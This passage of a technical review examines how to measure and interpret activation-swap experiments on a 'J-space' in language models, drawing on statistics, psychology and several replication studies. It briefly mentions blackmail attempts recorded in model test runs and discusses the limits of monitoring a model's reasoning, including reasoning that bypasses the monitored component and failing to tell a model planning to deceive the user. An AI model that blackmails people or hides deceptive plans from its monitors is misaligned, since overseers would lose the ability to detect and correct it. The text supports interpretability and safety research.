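The same edit can have a small effect on one measure and a large effect on another. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-lens vectors between token positions. This changed the model's top prediction at 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layers. But it also reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, and zeroing random heads caused no such drop. The ordinary-text figure averages over many positions where the next word has little to do with the J-space, while the concept-reporting task was chosen because it should depend on the J-space.

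### Log-probability, success rate, divergence and accuracy

The change in log-probability is the natural logarithm of the target answer's probability after an edit, minus the logarithm before it. A tenfold rise in probability is a change of 2.3, whatever the starting probability. In this invented example, a swap multiplies the target's probability by ten on three prompts, and the probabilities of all other answers shrink in proportion.

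| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target answer | 5% → 50% | 1% → 10% | 0.0001% → 0.001% |
| Probability of the original answer | 60% → 32% | 90% → 82% | 90% → 90% |
| Change in the target's log-probability | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Target becomes the top answer | Yes | No | No |
| Divergence between the distributions | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.000007 |

The swap changed the answer only on prompt A. There, the original answer led the target by 2.5 in log-probability, and the swap shifted the difference by 2.9 in the target's favor. On prompt B, the lead was 4.5, and the swap reduced it by only 2.4.

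An average of log-probability changes gives prompt C as much weight as prompt A, although nobody would notice any difference in the model's answers to C. It can therefore make an edit look effective when the edit only makes very unlikely answers slightly less unlikely. However, the average does capture partial effects. In the arithmetic problem that Sonnet 4.5 answers with 49, swapping the J-lens vector for 7 with another number's vector made the answer implied by the new number much more likely, but 49 remained the top answer. The success rate, which measures how often the target becomes the top answer, would count this as a failure.

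The success rate depends on how strongly the model favored its original answers. In experiments by Komanduri and colleagues, wrong answers changed at smaller injection strengths than correct ones, so a researcher could get a higher success rate from the same edit by choosing prompts on which the model is unsure. The rate also depends on what counts as success. The J-space component succeeded on 59% of naming trials and 61% of two-hop prompts, but the naming task only required the target to reach the top five.

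The divergence in the last row of the table compares the whole distribution of next tokens before the edit, $p$, with the one after it, $q$:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence between the model's outputs before and after an edit counts every change, including changes unrelated to the predicted answer. For small edits, it grows with the square of the change in the token scores. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for unstated intermediates, ablating J-lens vectors caused about twice as much divergence as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. If the changes were small, that means the J-lens ablations moved the token scores only about 1.4 times as much.

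Task accuracy is closest to what users care about, but it has a floor and a ceiling. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a fall from 85% to 55% removes half of what the model achieved beyond guessing. Accuracy can also stay at 100% while the correct answer's lead over the other options shrinks to almost nothing. A good report would give the change in the lead alongside the success rate or accuracy, because the lead shows how close the failures came.

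### How precise the swap rates are

With 90 prompts, rates of 61% and 28% correspond to 55 and 25 successes. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

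| Swap | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-space components, two-hop prompts | 55 of 90 | 61% | 51–71% |
| Remainders, two-hop prompts | 25 of 90 | 28% | 20–38% |
| Remainders with J-lens coordinates clamped | 5 of 90 | 6% | 2–12% |
| J-lens vectors for countries | 42 of 48 | 88% | 75–94% |
| J-lens vectors for number words | 0 of 48 | 0% | 0–7% |

All 48 trials with the number words failed, so the simpler textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, would have zero width and wrongly imply that success is impossible.

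The component's rate exceeds the remainder's by 33 percentage points. If the two rates came from separate sets of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 19 to 46 points. But both swaps used the same 90 prompts, so a better analysis looks at the prompts on which only one swap succeeded. The difference is least certain if the two swaps never succeeded on the same prompt, in which case only the component's swap worked on 55 prompts and only the remainder's on 25. Even then, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in a thousand experiments. All these calculations treat the prompts as independent, and the intervals should be wider if many prompts rely on the same few intermediates.

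### Compared with what?

A rate of 61% means little until it is compared with the rate for swapping the full representation, which shows how much of the achievable effect the component retains. If swapping the whole probe changed 75% of answers as predicted, the J-space component would retain 81% of that effect and the remainder 37%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because either part alone may be enough on some prompts, so they aren't shares of a whole.

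The choice of denominator can double the apparent effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four open models judge whether statements are true, using pairs of one true and one false statement. In Llama-3-8B, giving one neuron the value it has on the other statement of the pair reduced the correct verdict's lead, added up over both statements, from 7.8 to 3.7. The paper describes this as 53% of the total effect. But giving every activation its value from the other statement would turn the lead into −7.8, a change of 15.6. The neuron's change of 4.1 is therefore 26% of the effect of a complete swap, which is still remarkable for one neuron.

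The J-space component succeeded 2.2 times as often as the remainder, and its odds of success were 4.1 times as high. Testing random directions of equal length shows how often simply disturbing the activations produces the predicted answer. That control rate is probably low, so a small change in it would greatly change the ratio. The component's 61% success rate is 61 times a control rate of 1% but 122 times a rate of 0.5%, so subtracting the control rate is safer than dividing by it.

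The J-space component looks strongest when its effect is measured per unit of variance. It has 10–15% of the probe's variance, and its success rate per unit of variance is 12–20 times the remainder's. Much of this advantage comes from the component's small share of the variance. Even if the remainder changed every answer, its success rate would be at most 1.2 percentage points per percent of variance, while the component's is at least 4. Dividing by length instead of variance reduces the advantage to a factor of 5–7. Both ratios support the claim that the component is unusually effective for its size, but neither shows which part contributes more to the answer.

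The gap between 61% and 28% supports the narrower conclusion that the J-space component determines the answer more often than the remainder when the two represent different concepts, probably by at least 19 points. The evidence against an independent role for the remainder is still the 6% rate under clamping.

### Strength and response

The size of an effect also depends on how far the edit moves the component. An edit at natural magnitude gives the component a value it would have on some other ordinary input, while an amplified edit moves it further. A dose-response curve plots the outcome against the strength of the edit, which shows whether the effect occurs at natural magnitude or only when the edit is amplified.

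Ahmad and colleagues define the dose for a neuron by comparing its values on the two statements of a pair:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value the experimenter sets, $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's two natural values, and $\Delta$ is the neuron's value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 after a full swap. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to its average over a data set, say 3, is a dose of −0.5. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which is beyond a full swap. Researchers call both edits ablation, but they can give very different results.

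Between doses of 1 and −1, the influence of most neurons and directions further downstream changed roughly linearly with dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses, and in the median case these lines predicted the influence at two other doses to within 9% of its range. The response levelled off beyond a full swap, so dividing the effect of a triple-strength edit by three would underestimate the effect at normal strength.

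Success rates usually follow a different curve, because an answer changes only once its lead is gone. A steady decline in the lead can therefore produce a sudden jump in successes. If every original answer led by 4 and each unit of strength removed 3, the success rate would be 0% at normal strength and 100% at double strength.

A single average can hide large differences between categories, as it does for the 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words described earlier. Countries accounted for 42 of the 76 successes at normal strength, while months worked in part, animals rarely and number words never. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the answer the swap was expected to produce often appeared further down the model's ranking.

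Doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101. Only six country swaps had failed at normal strength, so at least 19 of the 25 additional successes came from other categories. The 40% success rate at normal strength is a better estimate of how much the J-lens coordinates matter in ordinary processing than the 53% at double strength, which reflects a stronger intervention.

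Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present. Countries were the most strongly present and number words the least. The swap formula partly explains these failures, because it only exchanges amounts that the activation already contains. If the coordinates of the two concepts are 5.6 and 0.8, a normal swap changes each by 4.8. If they are 1.2 and 0.8, a normal swap changes each by only 0.4, and a double-strength swap by 0.8.

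Two swaps with the same nominal strength can therefore change the activations by very different amounts. The number-word swaps may have failed because the edits were tiny, even if the model is sensitive to those directions. We could test this by injecting the same absolute amount in every category, over a range of amounts, and comparing how the effect changes with the amount. If the number words still had no effect at amounts typical of countries, we could conclude that the model hardly responds to those vectors.

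### What psychologists learned about effect size

Psychologists have long argued about how to describe effects that seem small. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) proposed translating a correlation $r$ into two success rates, $50\% + r/2$ with a treatment and $50\% - r/2$ without it. The average effect of psychotherapy, a correlation of 0.32, accounts for only 10% of the variance in outcomes. In this display, it appears as a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%.

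The two-hop result gives a similar contrast. The correlation between which part Gurnee and colleagues swapped and whether the swap succeeded is 0.34, so the choice of part accounts for only 11% of the variance in success. The binomial effect size display converts this correlation into success rates of 67% and 33%, while the actual rates were 61% and 28%. Thompson and Schumacker (1997), in *An Evaluation of Rosenthal and Rubin's Binomial Effect Size Display*, concluded that the display adds little to the raw percentages, which are always available for swaps.

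The display can also mislead when the outcome is rare. Rosenthal (1990) applied it to a trial of aspirin against heart attacks, in which the correlation was 0.034 and the share of variance 0.11%. The display shows a difference of 3.4 percentage points, but according to Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, the result implied 85 fewer heart attacks in a sample of 10,845 people, or 0.8 percentage points. The display therefore makes the difference look about four times as large as it was, while the share of variance makes a worthwhile treatment look useless. For rare behaviours, such as the 13 blackmail attempts in 180 runs mentioned earlier, it's best to give the counts.

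Funder and Ozer object to squaring correlations and use a coin game to show why. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins 5 cents if the nickel lands heads and 10 cents if the dime does. The nickel accounts for 20% of the variance in winnings and the dime for 80%, which suggests that the dime matters four times as much. The correlations are 0.45 and 0.89, which correctly imply that it matters twice as much. Shares of activation variance are also squared quantities, so they exaggerate differences in size in the same way.

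They also criticise the common practice of calling correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 small, medium and large, labels that the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced reluctantly. In psychology, they consider 0.3 large and suspect that anything above 0.4 is an overestimate. These numbers don't carry over to neural networks, where the experimenter can hold the prompt and every other activation fixed, and a complete swap of activations changes the answer every time. But they also recommend comparing an effect with well-understood ones or working out its practical consequences, and this applies to neural networks too. Useful benchmarks for a J-space swap would be a swap of the full probe, a swap of the answer itself and an edit to a component whose role is already known.

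Funder and Ozer also defend small effects, partly with Abelson's argument that such effects can add up over many occasions. Primbs and colleagues (2022), replying to other authors who argued similarly, warn that such arguments could justify calling any small effect important. Researchers can directly measure whether the effect of a network component accumulates over a long output, so they have little reason to assume that it does.

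### Choosing a standard in advance

If a component had to change at least half of all answers to count as part of a mechanism, the rule would reject some real mechanisms and accept some artefacts. The success rate depends on how sure the model was, how strong the edit is and whether other parts can supply the same information. A genuine component with a good backup could therefore fail the test, and a direction that the network never normally uses could pass if the edit is strong enough. Any other universal threshold would have the same problem, although fixing one would stop researchers from lowering it after seeing their results.

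It makes more sense to choose a threshold for each claim before running the experiment. To test the claim that the J-space component is privileged in two-hop reasoning, researchers could use prompts that the model answers correctly without an edit. The main outcome could be whether the predicted answer ranks first after the edit, and the second could be how much the original answer's lead changes. The researchers would compare the J-space component with the remainder, both at natural magnitude, and report amplified edits separately.

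They would also need to have stated the smallest difference they considered meaningful before seeing the result, because a minimum set afterwards could be chosen to fit it. The interval of 19–46 percentage points would support the claim if the minimum were 15 points, but would be inconclusive if it were 25, because the interval includes values above and below 25.

A claim that an effect is too small to matter also needs a limit. Suppose someone wants to monitor a model's reasoning through the J-lens and can tolerate the remainder changing the answer by another route on up to 10% of prompts. The observed rate under clamping was 6%, but its interval extends to 12%, so the experiment doesn't establish that the monitoring is good enough, though a larger one might. With 90 prompts, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about ±10 points, and reducing it to ±5 points takes about 380 prompts.

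## Testing whether it is one working part or a convenient boundary

Every J-lens vector could affect the model's reasoning without the J-space being a single part of the network. Some directions might help with arithmetic and others with fiction, with separate circuits producing and using each kind. A method that searches for influential directions would still put them all in one set.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study consciousness in AI systems, draw this distinction in a commentary that Anthropic invited. The weaker claim is that the model has a "privileged set" of representations that are available for report and flexible reasoning. A "privileged stream" also needs something that holds these representations together, such as shared mechanisms that admit and distribute them, or current contents that influence what enters next. They consider the evidence strong for a set but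 only suggestive for a stream.

### The same information inside and outside

If the J-space is a distinct part, information in it should have effects that the same information elsewhere does not have. The swap of Spanish for French by Gurnee and colleagues, described earlier, tests this. The swap changed what Sonnet 4.5 reported about a passage but not the language in which the model continued it.

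The swap applied only while the model processed the question, so the Spanish words of the passage stayed intact and later layers could attend to them when continuing the text. But the model could also have attended to those words before naming a famous author, and in that case its answer followed the swap.

A second experiment uses line length, which language models track to place line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eleven passages with regular line lengths and asked it to continue the text, to state the number of characters in a line, or to give the first letter of that number. When it continued one passage, it put line breaks in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top J-lens words. When asked for the count, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. They appeared at even more positions when it had to give the first letter, although it never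 output a number. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answers from "46" to "65" and from "F" to "S", but didn't move the line break.

The swap didn't move the line break, but this is weak evidence because the J-space contained almost no numbers to swap during that task. The model's correct line breaks are stronger evidence, since it must have kept the count outside the J-space. In the language experiment, by contrast, "Spanish" was in the J-space even while the model continued the text, so there was something to swap.

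Grammar follows the same pattern. When the model had to predict the next word of a text, it supplied an adjective where the sentence needed one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens readings. When the model had to name the next part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the readings at three positions in the same text.

These experiments provide only half the evidence needed. The other half would be to show that editing the character count outside the J-space moves the line break without changing the number the model reports. Without that result, line breaking might just be harder to disturb than reporting.

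Gurnee and colleagues expect flexible tasks to need the J-space and automatic ones to bypass it, but they cannot tell in advance which kind a given task is. They suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic", but then no result could contradict the prediction. They also list one-step factual recall as automatic, yet ablating the J-space severely impaired performance on trivia questions. A real test would require classifying the tasks beforehand by some other measure, such as the number of unstated steps they require.

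The split may also be absent in smaller models. In *JLence*, an independent reproduction on open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the Spanish–French swap changed the stated language but also turned the continuation into fluent French. An ablation experiment on Gemma-2-9b removed either 40 leading J-space directions or an equally large random subspace:

| Directions removed | Fall in multi-step reasoning | Fall in automatic abilities |
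|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random subspace | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The developer concluded that the ablation was not selective, because removing the J-space and removing a random subspace harmed reasoning about equally. The developer attributed this to the models' size and to a simpler method, which removed the same directions on every input. But the J-space ablation did less than half as much harm to the automatic abilities, which suggests some selectivity. A comparison with only one random subspace is not enough to settle whether the ablation was selective.

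### Amplification and relay

A shared part should leave traces in the network's weights. One place to look is the MLP in the next layer. Gurnee and colleagues feed it a single direction $v$ of length 1 and compare the length of its output with the typical length for random directions $u$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_u \lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u) \rVert}$$

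A typical random direction has a gain of 1. The gain of J-lens vectors is also near 1 in the first third of the layers, then rises to about 10 before falling near the output. For the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to, the gain stays near 1 throughout. The measure is approximate because an MLP may respond differently to a direction when the rest of the activation is present.

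The J-lens partly selects for high gain. Its averaged Jacobian includes the next layer's MLP, so directions that the MLP amplifies tend to have larger effects on the output. Butlin and colleagues make the general point that we should expect a method designed to find influential directions to find widely influential ones. The dictionary of random, wordless directions proposed earlier would also be a suitable control here.

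Gurnee and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoder directions, sorting them by how sharply each one's J-lens scores concentrated on a few tokens. The top 1% had the highest gain, and the bottom half stayed near 1. In the early layers of the J-space's range, the top 1% had even higher gain than the J-lens vectors themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that the J-lens only partly captures the directions the network uses. If so, the boundary of the J-space doesn't match the boundary of the group of directions the network amplifies.

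The attention heads that relay J-lens vectors are better evidence of a single working part. As described earlier, the best 1% of these heads outperform heads selected in the same way for a rotated copy of the vectors, and zeroing their outputs sharply reduces reports of injected concepts. Zeroing them also directly changes the J-lens readings. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens words remained, compared with 86% after zeroing random heads.

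This is the kind of shared mechanism that Butlin and colleagues are looking for, because a few heads serve many vectors. But the selection scores average over the whole vocabulary, so one head might mainly relay countries and another emotions. One could test this by zeroing the heads one at a time and measuring the loss separately for countries, numbers, planned rhymes and other contents. If the J-space is one part, removing each head should affect all of them to a similar degree.

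### Edges in depth and limits on content

The J-space seems to begin and end at particular depths. Gurnee and colleagues measured how the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another in each layer, then compared that arrangement between every pair of layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle and a short end. Nanda found a similar but less clean pattern in Qwen 3.6 27B, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

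Since this analysis uses only J-lens vectors, the early boundary could mark the depth at which the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test without the lens, using ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from B to A as $\alpha$ rose. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near B and then switched abruptly to A.

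Layer 38 is also where J-lens readings become meaningful, so two quite different methods give the same boundary. But the switch occurs in the whole activation, and the J-space part just becomes sharp somewhat sooner. The result therefore supports a boundary between early and middle layers, but not one between the J-space and the rest of the activation at the same layer.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache looked for this kind of switch in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) because their theory of consciousness predicts it. They argue that information in the brain enters a shared "global workspace" suddenly and completely, and that this workspace holds only a little at a time. They initially considered sudden entry unproven in Claude, and the ambiguity experiment came after their first draft. They now see signs of limited capacity in Claude but are unsure whether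 its limits resemble those of humans.

Gurnee and colleagues put the J-space's capacity at about 25 concepts, which seems high to them compared with the three or four items in human working memory. They suspect this count is inflated, so they suggest thinking of the contents as a single "state of mind". They also infer that capacity is limited from the J-space's small share of variance, but this doesn't follow, because variance doesn't measure how much information a component can hold.

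Their word-list experiments are more relevant. When an 80-word list contained only animals, nearly all the animals on it appeared in the J-lens readings within the first few items, including ones the model had not read yet, and they stayed there as the list went on. When the list changed to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. New contents appear to push out old ones, as one would expect in a stream, but a simpler explanation is that the readings follow the current topic.

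A test can separate these explanations only if the model has a reason to keep both contents. In the copying task described earlier, an arithmetic problem and another concept tended not to appear at the same token, but two concepts showed no such tendency, so the evidence for competition is mixed.

### A boundary chosen after the results

The J-space may have no sharp boundary among the directions at a single layer. An independent researcher fitted a J-lens to layer 53 of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and split concept vectors differently from Gurnee and colleagues. The J-space part was the vector's projection onto the $r$ leading directions of the averaged Jacobian, and the other part was the remainder. The researcher rescaled both parts to the length of the original vector, injected them separately and asked the model whether it noticed a thought.

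According to the published account, 200 directions held 6% of the concept vectors' energy (their squared length), 1,076 held 50% and 4,450 held 90%. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so $r$ random orthogonal directions would hold $r/8{,}192$ of a vector's energy on average.

| Directions | Reported share | Random subspace of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 2% |
| 1,076 | 50% | 13% |
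| 2,000 | about 30% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 49% |
| 4,450 | 90% | 54% |

These shares cannot all measure the same thing, because adding directions never lowers a share. The figures for 2,000 and 4,000 describe the parts the researcher injected. The 50% and 90% may describe the Jacobian's strength, summed over its leading directions. If so, the J-space part at 2,000 directions held little more energy than a random subspace would. The 6% also doesn't replicate the 6–7% found in Claude, although the researcher believed it did. The 6% comes from a projection on 200 fixed directions, while the Claude figure comes from a sum of 16 J-lens vectors chosen for each concept.

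With 200 directions and six concepts, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for the J-space part (2.5%) than for the remainder (0.2%), as expected. With 16 concepts, the result reversed. The model named about half of the concepts when the remainder was injected and none when the J-space part was. The researcher then tried other values of $r$. Random directions had raised the probability of "yes" more than real concepts did, so the researcher now counted only whether the model named the concept. With 2,000 directions, the model named 80% of the concepts from the J-space part and none from the remainder.

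The researcher had a good reason to change the outcome measure. The choice of boundary is a bigger problem, because some value of $r$ was almost certain to give the expected result. At $r = 0$ the remainder is the whole concept vector, and at $r = 8{,}192$ the J-space part is the whole vector. If the model can name the concept from the whole vector, that ability has to move from the remainder to the J-space part as $r$ increases, even if the directions are in random order.

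The prediction is that the model can report only what is in the J-space, but choosing the value of $r$ with the clearest contrast makes this close to a definition. The location of the change is still informative. It came between 800 and 2,000 directions, or 10–24% of the dimensions, whereas a random order would put it near the middle. A proper test would choose $r$ using some of the concepts, measure the naming rates on the others, and repeat the entire search with randomly rotated directions.

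After setting the boundary, the researcher ran one new test, which combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another, such as "justice" with "loneliness". In 12 trials, the model named a concept three times, always the one from the J-space part. If both concepts were equally likely to be named, this would happen by chance one time in eight.

On neutral text, the remainder raised the log-probability of the concept's own token by an average of 13.7 to 21.1, which multiplies its probability by roughly a million or more. The probability must have been tiny to begin with, so this doesn't mean that the model went on to say the word. But the boundary was meant to separate what the model can express from what it can't, and the remainder strongly promoted the word despite being on the "can't" side.

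### Replications in other models

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with a J-lens fitted to only 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to think of a concept was moderately successful at making that concept appear in the readings. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words also worked. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and the two-hop results were ambiguous for the reason given earlier. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the failures matter for the question of reasoning because planned rhymes and step-by-step sums are some of the best evidence that the J-space carries unspoken steps.

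*JLence* counts five of six findings as reproduced. One was that swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. A control tested whether the same edit also changed the answer for Germany's capital. It didn't in Qwen2.5-7B, but Gemma-2-9b answered Beijing with a probability of 72%. In Gemma, the edit seems to have replaced European countries in general rather than just France.

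A third replication failed. An independent researcher compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models, using 60 prompts the J-lens had not been fitted to. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. It was also better at predicting words up to five tokens ahead. Fitting the J-lens to 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where massive activations are common, improved the J-lens's early-layer rankings about twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better.

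These results are little evidence about the J-space in Claude. The larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Predicting the next token is also the wrong test, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens does this poorly even in their own model. Its weak prediction of later words is more concerning, because the J-lens is designed to include effects on later positions. Nobody looked for unspoken intermediates in these models or swapped them, so the experiment doesn't test the claims about reasoning.

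### Effects found outside the J-space

Kawada and Kellis (2026) present more serious contrary evidence in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a study of how models use information from outside sources. They gave models problems such as 4 × 28 + 15 together with a wrong calculator result, such as 137 instead of 127. They then swapped parts of the activations between a run in which the model adopted the calculator's result and one in which it did not.

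| Part swapped | Llama-3.1-8B: value adopted | Qwen3-8B: value adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Whole activation | 0 | 13 |
| J-space component | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |

Swapping the remainder produced the entire effect in Llama, and 10 of the 12 changes that swapping everything produced in Qwen. The result held when the researchers allowed anywhere from 5 to 200 J-lens vectors. They swapped the parts at the sizes that occurred in the two runs, so the experiment is closer to the models' normal operation than one that rescales the parts to equal length.

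The J-lens showed words such as "incorrectly" and "instead" at the relevant position in Llama, so the J-space component contained readable information about the suggested value. However, the decision did not depend on that information.

Swapping the J-space component in Llama didn't change any of the answer counts, but this could also happen if the edit was too small to have an effect. It would help to test whether the same kind of swap can change some other answer in the same model. These models are also much smaller than Claude, and adopting a number from the prompt may be one of the automatic tasks that bypass the J-space. But nobody classified it as automatic beforehand, so that defence is circular in the way described above.

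Kawada and Kellis limit their result to the J-lens. When they rebuilt Llama's activations from the 25 largest sparse autoencoder directions at each layer, swapping that component reproduced 75% of the full effect, although swapping the remainder also reproduced most of it. A small, readable component other than the J-space can therefore influence this decision. Two sparse dictionaries divided the same activations differently and led to opposite conclusions about where the decision lay.

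In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space represents who did what to whom. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a list of active words is not enough to tell them apart. The team trained linear probes to tell whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted on, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

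| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Remainder | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| J-space component | 59% | 57% | 57% |

The remainder contained nearly all of the readable information about roles, and the J-space component contained slightly less than an arbitrary subspace did. At the same position, probes trained on the whole activation did worse than guessing when tested on a pair of people left out of the training data, so the high scores do not show a general code for "the one who acts". The probes had evidently learned something specific to doctors and nurses, or to teachers and students.

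The causal results are less clear. Pushing activations along a direction fitted to the roles affected how the models identified who acted no more than control pushes did. A separate check on the editing method failed in all three models, because swapping two people's J-lens vectors changed the relevant probability by less than half a percentage point. The edits could therefore have been too weak to produce an effect.

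Ablation caused damage specific to roles in only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's name lowered its accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while its accuracy at recalling which person matched a description stayed at 92%. Three versions of the lens gave similar results, and a random ablation did almost no harm. The J-space component therefore seems to matter for working out roles in this model, even though a probe could barely read roles from that component.

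If the table is taken literally, the J-space holds the participants in an event but not the relations between them. Dawlah and colleagues point out that someone monitoring only the J-space for safety would then be unable to distinguish a model that plans to deceive the user from one that believes the user plans to deceive it. Gurnee and colleagues had already warned that their method treats the J-space's contents as a "flat collection" and may miss how the model combines them.

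### What the J-space may approximate

Nanda explains why a network might have something like the J-space even if it is not a separate component. For example, on reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the next sentence will concern sport. Many later computations might use that fact, and many other names lead to it, so it is efficient for them all to share one direction for "basketball". A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit uses does not need a shared direction. On this account, the J-space approximates a working memory for widely used intermediate results, and we would expect some reasoning to take place outside it.

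This explanation fits the mixed evidence better than a sealed compartment would. It predicts that some tasks will bypass the J-space, and also that the same concept should appear there when many computations need it and be absent when one dedicated circuit handles it. The line-length experiment shows roughly this pattern. Nanda is convinced that such a working memory exists, but not of all the finer claims about its structure, and he doesn't think the J-lens is the uniquely correct way to find it.

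Dehaene and Naccache go further in comparing the J-space to the brain's workspace, but they also describe the J-space as a set of directions in units that carry other information too, rather than a dedicated population of units. They consider this difference unimportant for whether a machine can process information consciously, but it matters a great deal for deciding where a component ends, because no unit belongs to the J-space alone and there is no anatomical border to check the method against.

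Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found such a border. They have no evidence that the rest of the model is made up of separate specialised modules, as the brain theory requires, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell workspace contents from preparation for the next word. They also do not think monitoring the J-space is enough to catch every harmful plan.

The clearest sign that the exact boundary is a convenience is that it depends on the vocabulary. Butlin and colleagues note that a model may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog", although its real working memory might have one representation for dogs and another for sheepdogs. Nanda's team found an example in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens readings of puns, crossword clues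 and other ambiguous texts, and pushing against their directions made the model less likely to recognise wordplay. An English-language model might represent the same thing, but a lens limited to single English tokens would have no vector for it. Adding a token to the vocabulary could therefore enlarge the J-space without changing the computation in the layers it describes.
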